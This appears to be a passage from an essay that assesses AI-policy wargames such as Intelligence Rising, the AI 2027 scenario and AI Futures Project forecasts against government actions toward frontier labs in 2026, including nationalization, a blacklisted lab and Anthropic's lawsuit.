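Suppose no company had won alone in any of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If the games were independent trials, the true rate of such wins could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That rate would apply only to this game, because its designers decide how fast AI improves, what a government may do in one turn and how much a player can hide. A game that lets officials nationalize a company by announcing it will produce more takeovers than one that makes them find a legal basis, pay the owners and keep the staff.

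Players also know that the game is about dangerous AI, so they will probably look for danger and feel that doing nothing would waste everyone's time. Real officials have wars, elections and budgets to think about, and can ignore a briefing. Players risk nothing by seizing a company or threatening China in a game.

Much of the evidence comes from the same few people. Kokotajlo's group ran exercises, used them to write *AI 2027*, graded its predictions and then wrote *AI 2040*. The grading seems fairly strict, judging by what they wrote about China. But if the exercises and *AI 2027* agree, that may be because the same people designed both.

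RAND's researchers make a more modest case for games, arguing that they help identify which factors matter when nobody yet understands a problem well. By that standard, the exercises have done quite well. They featured stolen weights, officials who cannot judge a model for themselves and agreements that neither side can verify, all of which are important in 2026, whatever their exact probabilities.

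### Forecasts that leave the government out

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecasts are also less informative about government than they might seem. Its forecasters used to disagree about whether their dates allowed for political delays. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have explicitly forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so their figures don't measure the risk of political delay. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that a lab would have an automated coder by January 2030. If there were also a 20% chance that governments would delay it beyond that date, the overall probability would be 48%.

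A forecast of nationalization would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Someone who expected the future to follow *AI 2027* should predict that the US government would not own most of a frontier lab, but that officials would get a vote on whether a lab could keep using its best model. The question about the vote is much more relevant to a private exit. The answer to a question about the Defense Production Act would depend on which of the scenario's two endings occurred, since the president uses it against OpenBrain's competitors only after the committee votes to slow down.

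### AI 2027 and the events of 2026

The real government intervened sooner than the one in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, officials do little in 2026 except sign contracts, whereas real officials blacklisted a frontier lab that year and took two of its models off the market. Most of the government's part in the scenario takes place in 2027, so real events could still come to match it.

*AI 2027* foresaw that officials would become alarmed about hacking, tighten their control over a leading lab and withhold information from close allies. But Astral Codex Ten is generous in crediting it with foreseeing "something like the fight over Fable". In the scenario, OpenBrain and the president get along well until the leak, and the company never has to choose between obeying an order and suing. Judges hardly appear in the story, whereas Anthropic did sue.

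AI 2027 gives its leading company, OpenBrain, a longer lead than any real lab seemed to have in 2026. The fictional president has no good alternative to OpenBrain, which may be why he spends most of 2027 protecting it.

In both cases, officials acted after a warning that came from someone other than the company. Amazon told the White House about Fable 5. In the story, a whistleblower tells a newspaper about Agent-4, which no customer could have tested. The government in the story had already removed some of the employees most likely to give such a warning.

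*AI 2027* may also have changed the events that people now use to test it. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios, and so did many AI researchers. Officials who have read about a government acting too late might try to act earlier. If so, the scenario would look less accurate partly because it had helped them do that.
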